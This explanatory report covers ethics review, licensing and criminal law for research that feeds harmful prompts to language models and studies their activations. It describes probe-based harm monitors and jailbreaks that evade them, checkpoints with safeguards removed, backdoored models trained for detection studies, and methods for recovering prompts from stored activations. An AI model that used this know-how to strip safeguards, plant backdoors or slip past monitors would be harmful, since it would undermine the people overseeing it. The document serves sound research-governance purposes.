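# Ethics review and authorised use in research on harmful prompts and model internals

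## What this research handles and where its rules come from

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots. Safety researchers regularly give them requests for dangerous, abusive or illegal help to learn when a model complies, why it refuses, and whether a monitor could catch such a request in time. Some study the model's answers, and others study the numbers it computes while producing them. Either way, the research group holds material that could do harm elsewhere. The rules on what the group may keep, run and publish come from legislatures, the companies that supply the models, university ethics committees and the conferences that publish the papers, and nobody has merged them into one code.

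### What a study uses and produces

This research uses sets of prompts, the texts that users give a model. A harmful prompt is a request whose fulfilment would help someone cause serious harm, or one that is itself abusive. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of such prompts. Some write the prompts from scratch, while others rework existing collections or draw on people's exchanges with models. Two widely used collections are AdvBench, with 500 entries, and HarmBench, with about 2,400 test cases. Their makers defined harm differently. In AdvBench it means a breach of the model's safety constraints, while in HarmBench it means membership of a category such as violence, hate or self-harm. A paper's results on "harmful prompts" therefore apply to prompts that someone labelled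 harmful under a particular definition.

A download may contain more than a team expects. BeaverTails, another common collection, pairs each question with an answer, so a team that wants only the questions also acquires answers that annotators have labelled unsafe. Some prompts also come from posts written by real people. The public release of AEGIS 2.0, for example, omits some sensitive prompts. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) restored them by matching identifiers to Suicide Watch, a separate dataset of forum posts.

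The team then runs each prompt through the model. The model's software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to a token's list, based on that list and the lists of the tokens before it, and adds the adjustment to the list. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, also called hidden states, and the length of each list is the model's width. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next. This process is called a forward pass. The team can stop there and save the activations to disk without generating any new text.

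To generate text, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. The resulting text is the completion. A common argument is that activation studies carry less risk than generating harmful text because they need only one forward pass, not a finished completion.

Researchers usually put activations to work by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. The simplest kind takes the list of activations x from one layer and computes a score

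s = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each number in x and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels on the training prompts.

Khatri and colleagues did almost exactly this with a larger probe, a classifier of 12.6 million parameters. They ran prompts through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and kept the 4,096 activations of each prompt's last token at the final layer. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. The probe scored 99.1 on one public collection and about 83 on two others. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) likewise found that simple probes could predict harmful intent before the model had generated any text.

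Such scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful. Probes partly detect alarming vocabulary, and a team that promises an ethics committee a better safety monitor should allow for that.

Some studies also change the model. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them, whether original or altered by further training. A researcher might remove a model's tendency to refuse requests to see what remains inside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have trained thousands of public text models to disable their safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight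 AI Risk Management Framework*, point to evidence that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. An altered checkpoint therefore needs testing before anyone shares it, whatever its makers intended.

### Local models and hosted services

Much of what follows depends on where the model runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code are public. Two points on that range matter most here. Users of a hosted service send text to the company's computers through a programming interface (an API) and receive text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines under a licence.

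Activation studies mostly need downloadable weights, because hosted services seldom expose a model's internals. *TRACE* (2026) presents a method that uses activations to detect and correct harmful generation, and lists as a limitation that the method has little use with closed models behind an API.

A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its policies. It generally cannot do this for a copy on a university's machines, where the user can switch off any external filter. Mistakes are also harder to undo once people have downloaded a model, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with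 more than 3 million downloads a month. A university that publishes an altered checkpoint likewise cannot replace the copies others have downloaded.

Papers often use "our own model" loosely to mean a locally run model, which is one on machines that the researchers control. Khatri and colleagues ran Llama, but Meta made it, and the weights come with Meta's licence.

### The harms at issue

The rules address four kinds of harm. One is that dangerous information reaches people who will misuse it. *The Menlo Report* (2012), a set of ethical guidelines for computing research, warns that criminals can use published details of a weakness as a blueprint. A harmful completion can itself be such a blueprint, and an altered checkpoint can produce harmful completions on demand. Defensive methods carry the risk too, since the technique in *TRACE* for steering a model away from harmful text could also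 steer it towards such text. Results and artefacts that can serve both protection and harm are called dual-use.

The material can also distress the people who read it, whether researchers, students or hired annotators, even if none of it leaves the laboratory. *The Menlo Report* includes emotional well-being among the interests that researchers should weigh.

Possessing some material, especially sexual images of children, can be a crime regardless of the holder's purpose. The researcher risks prosecution, and making another copy wrongs the person depicted.

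The remaining harm is to people outside the study. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of a researcher who runs live malicious software to observe it and accidentally infects other people's computers. Language models raise the same problem once they can use tools, for example to send email or run commands. *PRISM* (2026) measured how changes to a model's activations raise its rate of unsafe tool use. The study used only simulated tools, so no generated action reached a real account or an external system.

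### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Police, prosecutors and courts enforce the law, as do regulators in areas such as data protection. Neither researchers nor universities can waive it.

Research teams have contractual obligations to whoever supplied the model or the data. Authorised use is use that the law, the supplier or the data's owner has permitted for a stated purpose, and a worthy aim is no substitute for that permission. A company may run a verification programme, which relaxes a model's safeguards for vetted users. It may also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under set conditions. A company that hosts a service can close the account of someone who breaks its terms, but a publisher of downloadable weights has less power to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models,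 which Meta's licence prohibited, as a sign that legal terms offer little practical protection once weights are public. University researchers are still easier to hold to a licence than anonymous misusers, because their papers name both the model and the authors.

An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, reviews an institution's research on human subjects. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that the United States requires IRB approval for all government-funded human-subjects research, and that American universities generally require it for the rest. Elsewhere, review may depend on the funder or on the researchers' own choice. An American IRB can suspend or end its approval of a study that departs from its requirements, under *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*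 in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

Professional norms are enforceable mainly because researchers need to publish. Under its call for papers, the 2026 USENIX Security conference requires every submission to discuss research ethics and rejects any that doesn't before reviewers read it. This discussion is usually an ethics statement, a part of the paper that sets out the harms considered, the precautions taken and the reasons for going ahead.

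These authorities can disagree, so an IRB's clearance may not settle whether an experiment is acceptable. In a well-known case, researchers tested whether they could slip flawed code into Linux, the open-source operating system, by submitting it to the volunteers who maintain it. They did not tell the volunteers about the test. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers consulted their IRB only after peer reviewers advised it, and the IRB then decided that the work was not human-subjects research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after wide criticism.

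### From Belmont to Menlo

Formal ethics review grew out of medical research. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it became available. Congress created a national commission on research ethics in July 1974. Its members worked out their principles over four days in February 1976 at the Belmont Conference Center, and the US government published them on 18 April 1979. HHS's *The Belmont Report*, the text on the website of the Department of Health and Human Services, gives three:

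- Respect for persons: treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to. In practice this means informed consent.
- Beneficence: do no harm, and make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as one can. This calls for a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, starting with the choice of subjects.

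In the late 1970s and early 1980s, HHS revised its regulations based on the commission's work. Fifteen federal departments and agencies later adopted the core of those regulations as the Common Rule, which IRBs apply today.

The Common Rule protects a "human subject", roughly a living person from whom a researcher obtains data by interacting with them, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Computing research often doesn't fit this definition well. Someone who studies a network of hijacked home computers could harm thousands of their owners without ever dealing with them. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), by a working group with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, addressed this problem in a draft in December 2011 and a version revised after public comment in August 2012.

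Dittrich and Kenneally's group proposed asking whether research could harm humans, not only whether it has human subjects. They kept the three Belmont principles but extended respect for persons to people whom a study affects without targeting them. They added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to check which laws and contracts apply, to be open about methods and results, and to answer for what they do. The group made this a separate principle because computing research can fall under many laws at once, some of which conflict across borders.

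A model is not a human subject, so research on harmful prompts may fall outside the Common Rule altogether if it uses only public prompts and activations. Under the Menlo test, it still needs a harm assessment.

*The Menlo Report* recommends no enforcement mechanism, and its influence has come through conferences that refer authors to it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that the Department of Homeland Security has marked it as archived and has named no replacement. This removes no legal duty, because the guidelines never created one, but it leaves the field's usual reference without an official maintainer. The text also predates modern language models by years. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed 1,154 security papers from 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers, and found no ethical standard that the whole community accepts.

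### An example study

A university team might want to know whether a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. It could take 1,000 harmful prompts from public benchmarks, add 1,000 harmless ones, and download an open-weight model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the dimensions that *Olmo 3* (2025) gives for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The team runs each prompt through the model once and saves the activations of the last token, the only token whose activations can reflect the entire prompt. Each prompt yields 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. The full set is about 262 million numbers, which take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes each and fit on a memory stick.

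The team then trains a probe on one layer at a time. A linear probe has 4,096 weights and there are only 2,000 prompts, so it can almost always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. The team therefore has to test it on prompts held back from training to see whether it has learned anything. Tsatsos held back whole types of prompt, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising familiar wording.

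So far, the study has involved no human participants and generated no text. The team is considering generating completions for 200 of the prompts, because a label on a request does not show whether the model would comply. It could also hire two outside annotators to judge those completions, and compare their verdicts. These additions would make the findings more informative, but the team would also be creating new harmful text and paying people to read it.

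Before it starts, the team has to decide:

1. whether its question requires completions, or whether activations are enough;
2. whether any of the prompts, or anything the model might generate from them, would be illegal to possess where the team works;
3. whether the model's licence and the benchmarks' terms permit the study, and what further permission a hosted model would require;
4. which ethics committee should see the plan, and whether the annotators, or prompts that real people wrote, make it human-subjects research;
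5. how to protect the people who read the material, where to store the files, and how to keep the model away from outside systems;
6. which of the prompts, activations, probes, completions and any altered checkpoints to release, whether to use gated access (release only to people who accept terms or whose request the team approves), and what to put in a restricted-use statement, the text that tells recipients who may use the material, for what, and what they must not do;
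7. where to submit the paper, and what its ethics statement must cover.

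## Whether studying activations is less risky than generating harmful text

The team in the example study first has to decide whether its question requires the model to generate completions. Recording only activations takes less compute, and some researchers also present it as an ethical safeguard.

### The case for stopping at activations

Researchers can record an open-weight model's activations by running each harmful prompt through it once, without generating an answer. If they let the model answer, some of the answers may be usable instructions that nobody had written down before. The answers can leak, and somebody has to read at least a sample of them. Recording only activations avoids both problems, though the researchers still hold the harmful prompts and the model weights. If they also run the model on their own machines, no harmful prompt reaches a company's live service.

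Compared with studying activations alone, generating completions adds risks and removes none. The added risk depends on what is already public. If anyone can download the prompts and the model, leaked completions give outsiders little they couldn't generate themselves. If the team has written its own prompts or altered the model, a leak may expose completions that aren't available anywhere else.

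Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make a version of this argument in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their method looks for hidden behaviour in a finished model, such as a backdoor, a response that only a particular cue sets off. They train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run new prompts through both. A large difference in activations suggests that the suspect model is computing something that the ordinary prompts did not trigger. Their test set had 518 groups of ten synthetic prompts, including some about weapons, hate and severe distress. The comparison needs only forward passes, so, in their words, "we do not elicit or store harmful completions" to detect the behaviour.

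That sentence covers only the detection step. To have something to detect, Haselhorst and colleagues also trained four backdoored models. One answers racist prompts with sexist content, and another makes romantic advances to users who disclose emotional distress. The researchers withheld these checkpoints and the harmful training examples. Their measurements produced no harmful text, but an ethics committee should ask about the whole project, which involved both harmful text and harmful models.

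### What activations can show on their own

A low-risk study is worth doing only if it can answer its research question. Recent probe studies show roughly what a team can learn without generating any completions.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 small models from four families. Each family supplied three variants: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version from which other people had removed the tendency to refuse. For each model, Llorente-Saguer took 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from a general collection, saved their activations to disk, and looked for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest such direction is

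w = (m_H − m_N) / ‖m_H − m_N‖

where m_H is the average activation list of the harmful prompts, m_N is the average for the harmless ones, and the division scales w to length 1. A new prompt with activations x gets the score w · x, which rises as x moves towards the harmful side. A further 50 prompts of each kind served to choose the layer. The final tests used held-back prompts and three harmful or harmless-but-alarming collections that had played no part in the fitting.

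A refined version of this direction reached an average AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the method caught only 79.7% of harmful ones. The simple average-difference direction had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught 70.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A team that promises a usable monitor should therefore report the catch rate as well as AUROC. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, even the better detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every harmful request it caught.

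Detection worked as well in the models that no longer refused as in the ordinary instruction-following versions, to within 0.003 AUROC. A model can therefore comply with a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. Completions alone could not have shown this, because a model that complies may write the same answer whether or not its activations mark the request as harmful.

Punctuation could easily have distorted Llorente-Saguer's results. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and most of the harmless prompts do not, so a classifier using only punctuation would have separated them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before the analysis, and also found that two reasonable ways of summarising a prompt's activations gave directions 73° apart, so there is no single "harm direction" that a probe could detect.

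*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studied seven open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. The team assembled 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, kept a fifth for testing, and ran each prompt through the model once. At every layer, they trained a small neural network to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of the last token. These probes reached up to 99% accuracy before the model had generated anything. In Qwen3-4B, the probes worked from the first layer onwards. A detector combining several layers stayed above 94% accuracy when attackers reworded the prompts to evade it.

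The 99% has limited meaning because the training data was narrow. All the harmful prompts came from descriptions of explicit images, and the harmless ones described scenes at home. On a more varied collection, which included tweets and requests for dangerous help, the combined detector's AUROC was only 0.72 for one Qwen model and 0.75 for another, so a probe trained on sexual content is a weak guide to requests about weapons.

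Neither study had to generate harmful answers to train its probes. But a good probe score shows only that a model processes two labelled groups of prompts differently, not that it would comply with the harmful ones or that its instructions would work. Liu and colleagues also argue that many jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to bypass a model's safeguards, succeed because the model detects the harm but does not act on it. That argument needs evidence from the model's answers, because their tests compare a harmful prompt that the model refuses with a reworded version meant to get an answer, and only a completion can show whether the model refused.

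Other probes are trained on the model's answer as well as the user's request. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on whole exchanges, mostly about chemical and biological weapons, so that a monitor could intervene while a model was still writing. The exchanges in these fields averaged about 3,000 tokens. For the chemical-weapons part, they generated training data with a version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without regard to harm. Probes trained with their new method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than the best earlier probes of this kind, at the same 1% rate of false alarms. The work may well have been worth its risks, but nobody could defend it by arguing that probes need no harmful text.

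### The prompts, and what stored activations reveal about them

A team studying activations still holds harmful prompts. This adds little risk when the prompts come from a public benchmark, because outsiders can already download them. It matters much more when the team has written new jailbreaks, or when the prompts are real people's words, like the forum posts about suicide that Khatri and colleagues restored to their dataset. In both cases the prompts themselves are sensitive, and declining to generate completions does not protect the people whose words were used.

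Recent work shows that deleting the prompts and keeping only the activations does not make the data anonymous, even though activations look like meaningless numbers.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token activations in a standard language model. The proof treats the activations as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth kind of function involved, two prompts produce the same activations either under every setting of the weights or only on a set of settings with zero volume. The researchers ruled out the first possibility by constructing a setting under which the activations differ. Weights that start at random therefore miss the zero-volume set with probability 1, and the researchers showed that ordinary training does not move the weights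 into it. They also tested this by comparing 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same activations in any model.

They also built a method for recovering the prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every token position. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so the method tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces those activations. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, and usually far fewer because the method tries likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered every token of ten-token prompts from compressed versions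 of two much larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reached a similar result on GPT-2 with a different search method. Its standard setting recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and a slower, more thorough one recovered 97.5%. An attacker could tell which recoveries had failed without seeing the original text, because feeding a wrong token back into the model produced an obvious mismatch.

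These attacks need activations from every position, whereas the example team plans to save only the last token's. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from the last token is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. Approximate recovery already works to some extent. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert the last token's activations into a form that a second language model could turn back into text. Training used 640,000 Wikipedia passages and took about seven hours on two high-end processors, which is well within reach of a university group.

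Zhao and colleagues recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token passages. They recovered less of the wording of longer passages, with a word-overlap score falling from about 0.60 out of 1 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones. The method captured the subject much better, with a topic score of at least 0.68 out of 1 even for 256-token passages. It also partly worked on short clinical summaries unlike anything in its training data, although it invented some details. Someone who stole the example team's file could therefore probably learn what many of the prompts were about and recover fragments of their wording.

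An attacker can train such a decoder without stealing any prompts. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that estimates a single activation list from physical signals and then decodes it into a prompt. The researchers produced the decoder's training data by running their own prompts through the public model. They excluded the 17 prompt templates used in the attack so that it would test the decoder on wording absent from its training data.

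A simpler method works for prompts that someone already suspects are in the file. Different prompts give different activations, so anyone with the same model can run a candidate text through it and look for a match, allowing for small rounding differences. For the example study, 1,000 forward passes would be enough to identify all the harmful prompts, but this would reveal only which public prompts the team had used. If the dataset contained forum posts, the same check could confirm that a particular person's post was in it.

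Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to both. They point out that the Hamburg data protection commissioner has treated model weights as not being personal data, but that the commissioner's reasoning concerned training data, not activations. Without waiting for regulators to settle this, a research team can store activations under the same conditions as the prompts that produced them.

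The main argument still holds despite the recovery results, because an attacker recovers the prompt. If the model never wrote an answer, the file contains no answer to recover. This changes if the team records activations while the model is generating, since those reflect the answer so far as well as the request.

Saving less data also makes it harder to recover the prompts. For prompts of 30 tokens, saving activations at every position would increase the example team's file from half a gigabyte to about 16 gigabytes and make exact recovery practical. The team should also avoid saving the model's next-token scores unless it needs them, because Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from such scores, using models of up to 3 billion parameters.

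### Hazardous words behind a refusal

Researchers can also translate activations into words, and the words may be hazardous even when the model refuses to answer. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine pairs of checkpoints made from Qwen1.5 models, three pairs at each size of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One checkpoint in each pair received only safety training. The other was trained on 1,000 harmful answers before receiving the same safety training.

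The two kinds of checkpoint responded similarly to 320 HarmBench requests, with an average rate of harmful compliance below 0.5% for both at every size. To examine the models' activations, Yang and colleagues used a "lens", a mathematical map that converts the activations at a middle layer into scores for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. They ran 800 prompts, 100 in each of eight categories such as physical harm, privacy abuse and cyber abuse. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words at each layer, at four points in each answer.

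A separate language model then classified each word by whether it was concretely relevant to the request and whether it named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. The model's input did not identify which checkpoint the word came from. The researchers counted the words that met both criteria, averaged the counts over a fixed band of middle and later layers, and compared the two checkpoints in each pair.

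Checkpoints that had undergone harmful training had more hazardous words in the word lists for their refusals. The difference averaged 0.11 words per list of 20 in the 4-billion-parameter model, and the category results imply about 0.07 in each of the other two models. A difference of 0.1 is one extra hazardous word in every ten lists. The difference peaked at about 0.26 near the middle of the 4-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, the checkpoints with harmful training had fewer hazardous words in two categories, cyber abuse and identity-targeted abuse.

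The size of the effect also depends on the lens. In a comparison using one training run per model size, the main lens gave differences of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10 from the smallest model to the largest, while a simpler lens gave −0.01, 0.05 and 0.04. The evidence supports a modest hidden difference in the two larger models, but in the smallest model the difference appears only with the main lens.

Two annotators checked part of the automatic judging. One rated 700 prompt-word pairs, and the other independently rated 100 of the same pairs. They agreed on 94% of the shared pairs, under a rule that allowed some tolerance. The first annotator confirmed 107 (97.3%) of the 110 words that the judge had marked as explicit hazards, which is good evidence that words marked as hazardous usually were. These results do not test the judge's separate decision about whether a word named a goal, a means or a precaution.

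The hidden difference was partly reflected in later behaviour. When Yang and colleagues trained both kinds of checkpoint on 200 further harmful examples, the 4-billion-parameter models with earlier harmful training complied with 44.8% of requests, compared with 32.9% for the others. After 800 examples, the two rates were nearly the same. Inspecting activations can therefore reveal a weakness that a refusal test misses, which is a benefit to weigh against the risks.

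In two published examples, the lens produced the words "phishing" and "credentials" while the model was refusing. A reader could have guessed both from the request, and neither is an instruction. Both were also rare, with "phishing" appearing in 5 of the 72 lists for its prompt and "credentials" in 1 of 72. A long list tied to a specific request could reveal more if it named particular materials or tools. Yang and colleagues keep their full lists under controlled access, which seems a sensible default.

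The bigger risk in their study came from the behavioural tests, which produced far more text than the activation readings, although those were also taken from answers the model had generated. The researchers tested eighteen checkpoints on 320 requests at each of six stages of further training, which produced 34,560 completions. On the published compliance rates, about 11,000 of those were harmful. Activations were the study's main measurement, but calling it a study of activations would leave out most of its hazardous output.

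### Probes and altered models

Some products of activation research can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them. This risk comes from what the team builds, so a study can carry it even if the model generates no completions.

Probes are usually among the safer products, but they can work on models other than the one they were built for. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, transferred safety probes from one company's model to another's without any labelled examples from the second model. Defenders could therefore reuse a monitor, but a team assessing the effects of releasing a probe should also consider its effects on other models.

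Altered checkpoints need the most care because they can produce harmful completions on demand. Llorente-Saguer downloaded altered versions that were already public, and so did not add to the number in existence. Haselhorst and colleagues created new ones but did not release them. A team that makes such a checkpoint gives up much of the advantage of an activation-only design, even if it never prompts the checkpoint.

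### How many completions a study needs

Many teams that set out to study activations end up generating text to check their labels, often with good reason, because a benchmark's label does not show whether the model would comply. A study that cannot answer its question has no benefit to justify holding the harmful material.

The number of completions depends on the study's design. The basic version of the example study needs none, and validating the labels on 200 prompts with one answer each adds 200. A full behavioural study might give all 1,000 harmful prompts to three models and sample five answers each time, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. This would produce 1,000 × 3 × 5 = 15,000 completions.

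Most of these completions could be harmless refusals. The expected number of harmful completions is the total multiplied by the rate at which the model complies. The *DANGERLENS* checkpoints give a realistic range for this rate, from about 0.2% after safety training to about 45% after further harmful training.

| Design | Completions | Harmful ones at 0.2% compliance | Harmful ones at 45% compliance |
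|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activations only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations with validation | 200 | Fewer than 1 | 90 |
| Behavioural study | 15,000 | 30 | 6,750 |

A validation study on a model without safeguards would therefore produce three times as much harmful text as a behavioural study that generated 75 times as many completions from well-behaved models. A committee that asks only how many completions a team plans to generate will miss this difference.

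The team should also decide how much precision it needs. With 200 randomly chosen prompts, it can estimate a compliance rate near 50% to within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Using all 1,000 would narrow this to about 3 points. If the purpose is to confirm that the labels are broadly right, the smaller sample is probably enough, and the other 800 completions would add hazardous text for little gain.

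The amount annotators read does not grow in proportion to the number of completions. At two minutes each, 200 completions would take each annotator nearly seven hours, which is manageable. Reading 15,000 would take 500 hours, so a team would almost certainly use an automatic classifier, as Yang and colleagues did for their behavioural tests. People might then read no more than in the smaller study, but the team would have much more harmful text to protect.

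### What "our own model" means

The other part of the argument is that the model runs on the researchers' own machines. This reduces some risks, because the team sends nothing to a live service and can disconnect the model from email, the web and other tools.

The phrase "our own model" still refers only to control, not ownership or permission, and that control may be incomplete. Słowikowski and Majewski, for example, developed their method on a workstation but sent larger jobs to a computing cluster. Clusters normally have many users and their own administrators, and may keep backups that a research team cannot delete. A team that uses a cluster needs to find out who can read the team's files.

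Running a model locally also means no outside company is watching for misuse, so the laboratory has to guard against misuse by its own members.

### Risk by artefact, and when the claim holds

Projects labelled "activation studies" differ widely in what they contain, so it is more useful to ask what files a project will create and what someone could do with each of them.

| Artefact | What an outsider could get from it | Level of risk |
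|---|---|---|
| Prompts from public benchmarks | Requests that anyone can download | Usually low |
| Unpublished prompts, or posts by real people | New ways round safeguards, or someone's private disclosures | Moderate to high, with or without completions |
| Activations of the last token | The topic and some wording of a prompt, or confirmation that a known text is in the file | The same as for the prompts |
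| Activations at every token | Possibly the exact prompt, for someone with the model's weights | The same as for the prompts |
| Scores for the next token | Short prompts, in some cases exactly | The same as for the prompts |
| Words read out from activations | Terms for harmful goals and means | Low for single words, higher for full lists tied to prompts |
| Probes | A monitor to reuse or to study | Usually low, but worth checking before release |
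| Completions | New harmful text, some of it perhaps usable | Low for refusals, potentially high for detailed compliance |
| Altered checkpoints without safeguards | Harmful completions on demand | High |

The levels are a judgement about typical cases, and the subject matter can change them. A completion that insults someone is harmful, but one that explains how to make a nerve agent could contribute to mass deaths.

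The claim that activation research is less risky holds under these conditions:

1. The team generates no completions at any stage, including when it prepares training data, checks labels or tests a monitor.
2. The prompts are already public and contain no private disclosures. Otherwise, the team protects the activations as carefully as the prompts.
3. The team does not turn activations back into text, or it handles the resulting words as potentially hazardous.
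4. The team creates no checkpoint with weaker safeguards.
5. The team really does control the machines, and the model has no access to outside systems.

The basic version of the example study meets all five if the team keeps its files on its own machine. The team can then fairly say that the study is less risky than one that generates answers to the same prompts. If the team adds the 200 completions, it should drop the general claim and report the number of completions, the model's compliance rate and why it needed them. The comparison does not show in either case that the team may lawfully hold the prompts.

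## Material and models that the law forbids, whatever the purpose

Holding or creating some files is a crime, so the example team has to check what its benchmarks contain before downloading them. The strictest rules concern child sexual abuse material, which includes realistic images made by software as well as photographs of real abuse.

### Why research is not a general defence

Neither English nor US federal criminal law has a general exception for research. Each offence has its own defences, and a researcher needs one that applies to their work.

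In England, the main offences are older than generative AI. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made, since an amendment in 1994. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession a separate offence, and a 2009 Act covers some images that do not look like photographs. Lawyers disagree about which offence fits an image that is highly realistic but recognisably synthetic, but a research team could face prosecution whichever one applies.

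Someone accused of possessing an indecent image can argue that they had a "legitimate reason". The High Court considered this defence in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), where a university lecturer said indecent images on a computer were for research. The court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason, but said courts were entitled to be sceptical of such claims. It also held that deliberately saving a copy counts as making an image, which the defence does not cover.

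A tester who asks a model for a child abuse image and gets one has made a new image, which is an offence. The tester would have a defence if making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but would have to prove this in court. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives criminal liability as the reason developers could not test their models for this material.

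Text falls under a different law, section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which prohibits possession of any item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A completion that explains how to groom a child could be such an item, even without an image. A legitimate reason is a defence under this section, but the researcher has to prove it.

### The UK offence of making or holding an image-generator

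The older laws cover images and written advice, but not the models that produce images. Parliament addressed this in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 29 April 2026. Section 72, which applies to England and Wales, creates two versions of a new offence:

- making or adapting a thing for use for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation;
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing.

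The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A checkpoint almost certainly qualifies, as would a smaller file that modifies a model when loaded with it. Whether holding it is an offence depends on what someone made or adapted it for. The obvious target is an image model further trained on abuse images, not an ordinary text model, even if a determined user could misuse it.

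It is less clear whether the offence covers a text checkpoint without refusals. The checkpoint might write instructions for an image model, which could count as "facilitating" the creation of an image. But a team that removed refusals to study them did not adapt the model for that use, so the offence should usually not apply. This would be less certain if the team had trained the checkpoint on requests for abuse images.

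The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet published in May, supports a narrow reading of the offence. In it, the government states that the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse material, and assures AI developers that it will not criminalise them. This is useful evidence of the government's intention, but courts will apply the Act's wording, which contains no exemption for developers or researchers.

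The Act includes several defences. One protects a person who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects people who possessed or supplied a generator without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was, but it does not cover making or adapting one. Others cover the security services, the communications regulator Ofcom and people assisting its online safety work.

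There is also a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety team could argue that its work prevents crime, and the argument is not absurd. But the team would have to prove it after being charged, so the defence is a poor basis for planning a study.

A university cannot avoid the offence by doing the work abroad, because the England and Wales version also applies to UK nationals and UK organisations acting overseas. If an organisation commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it is guilty too. The person who approves a project therefore has a personal reason to ask what its checkpoints are for.

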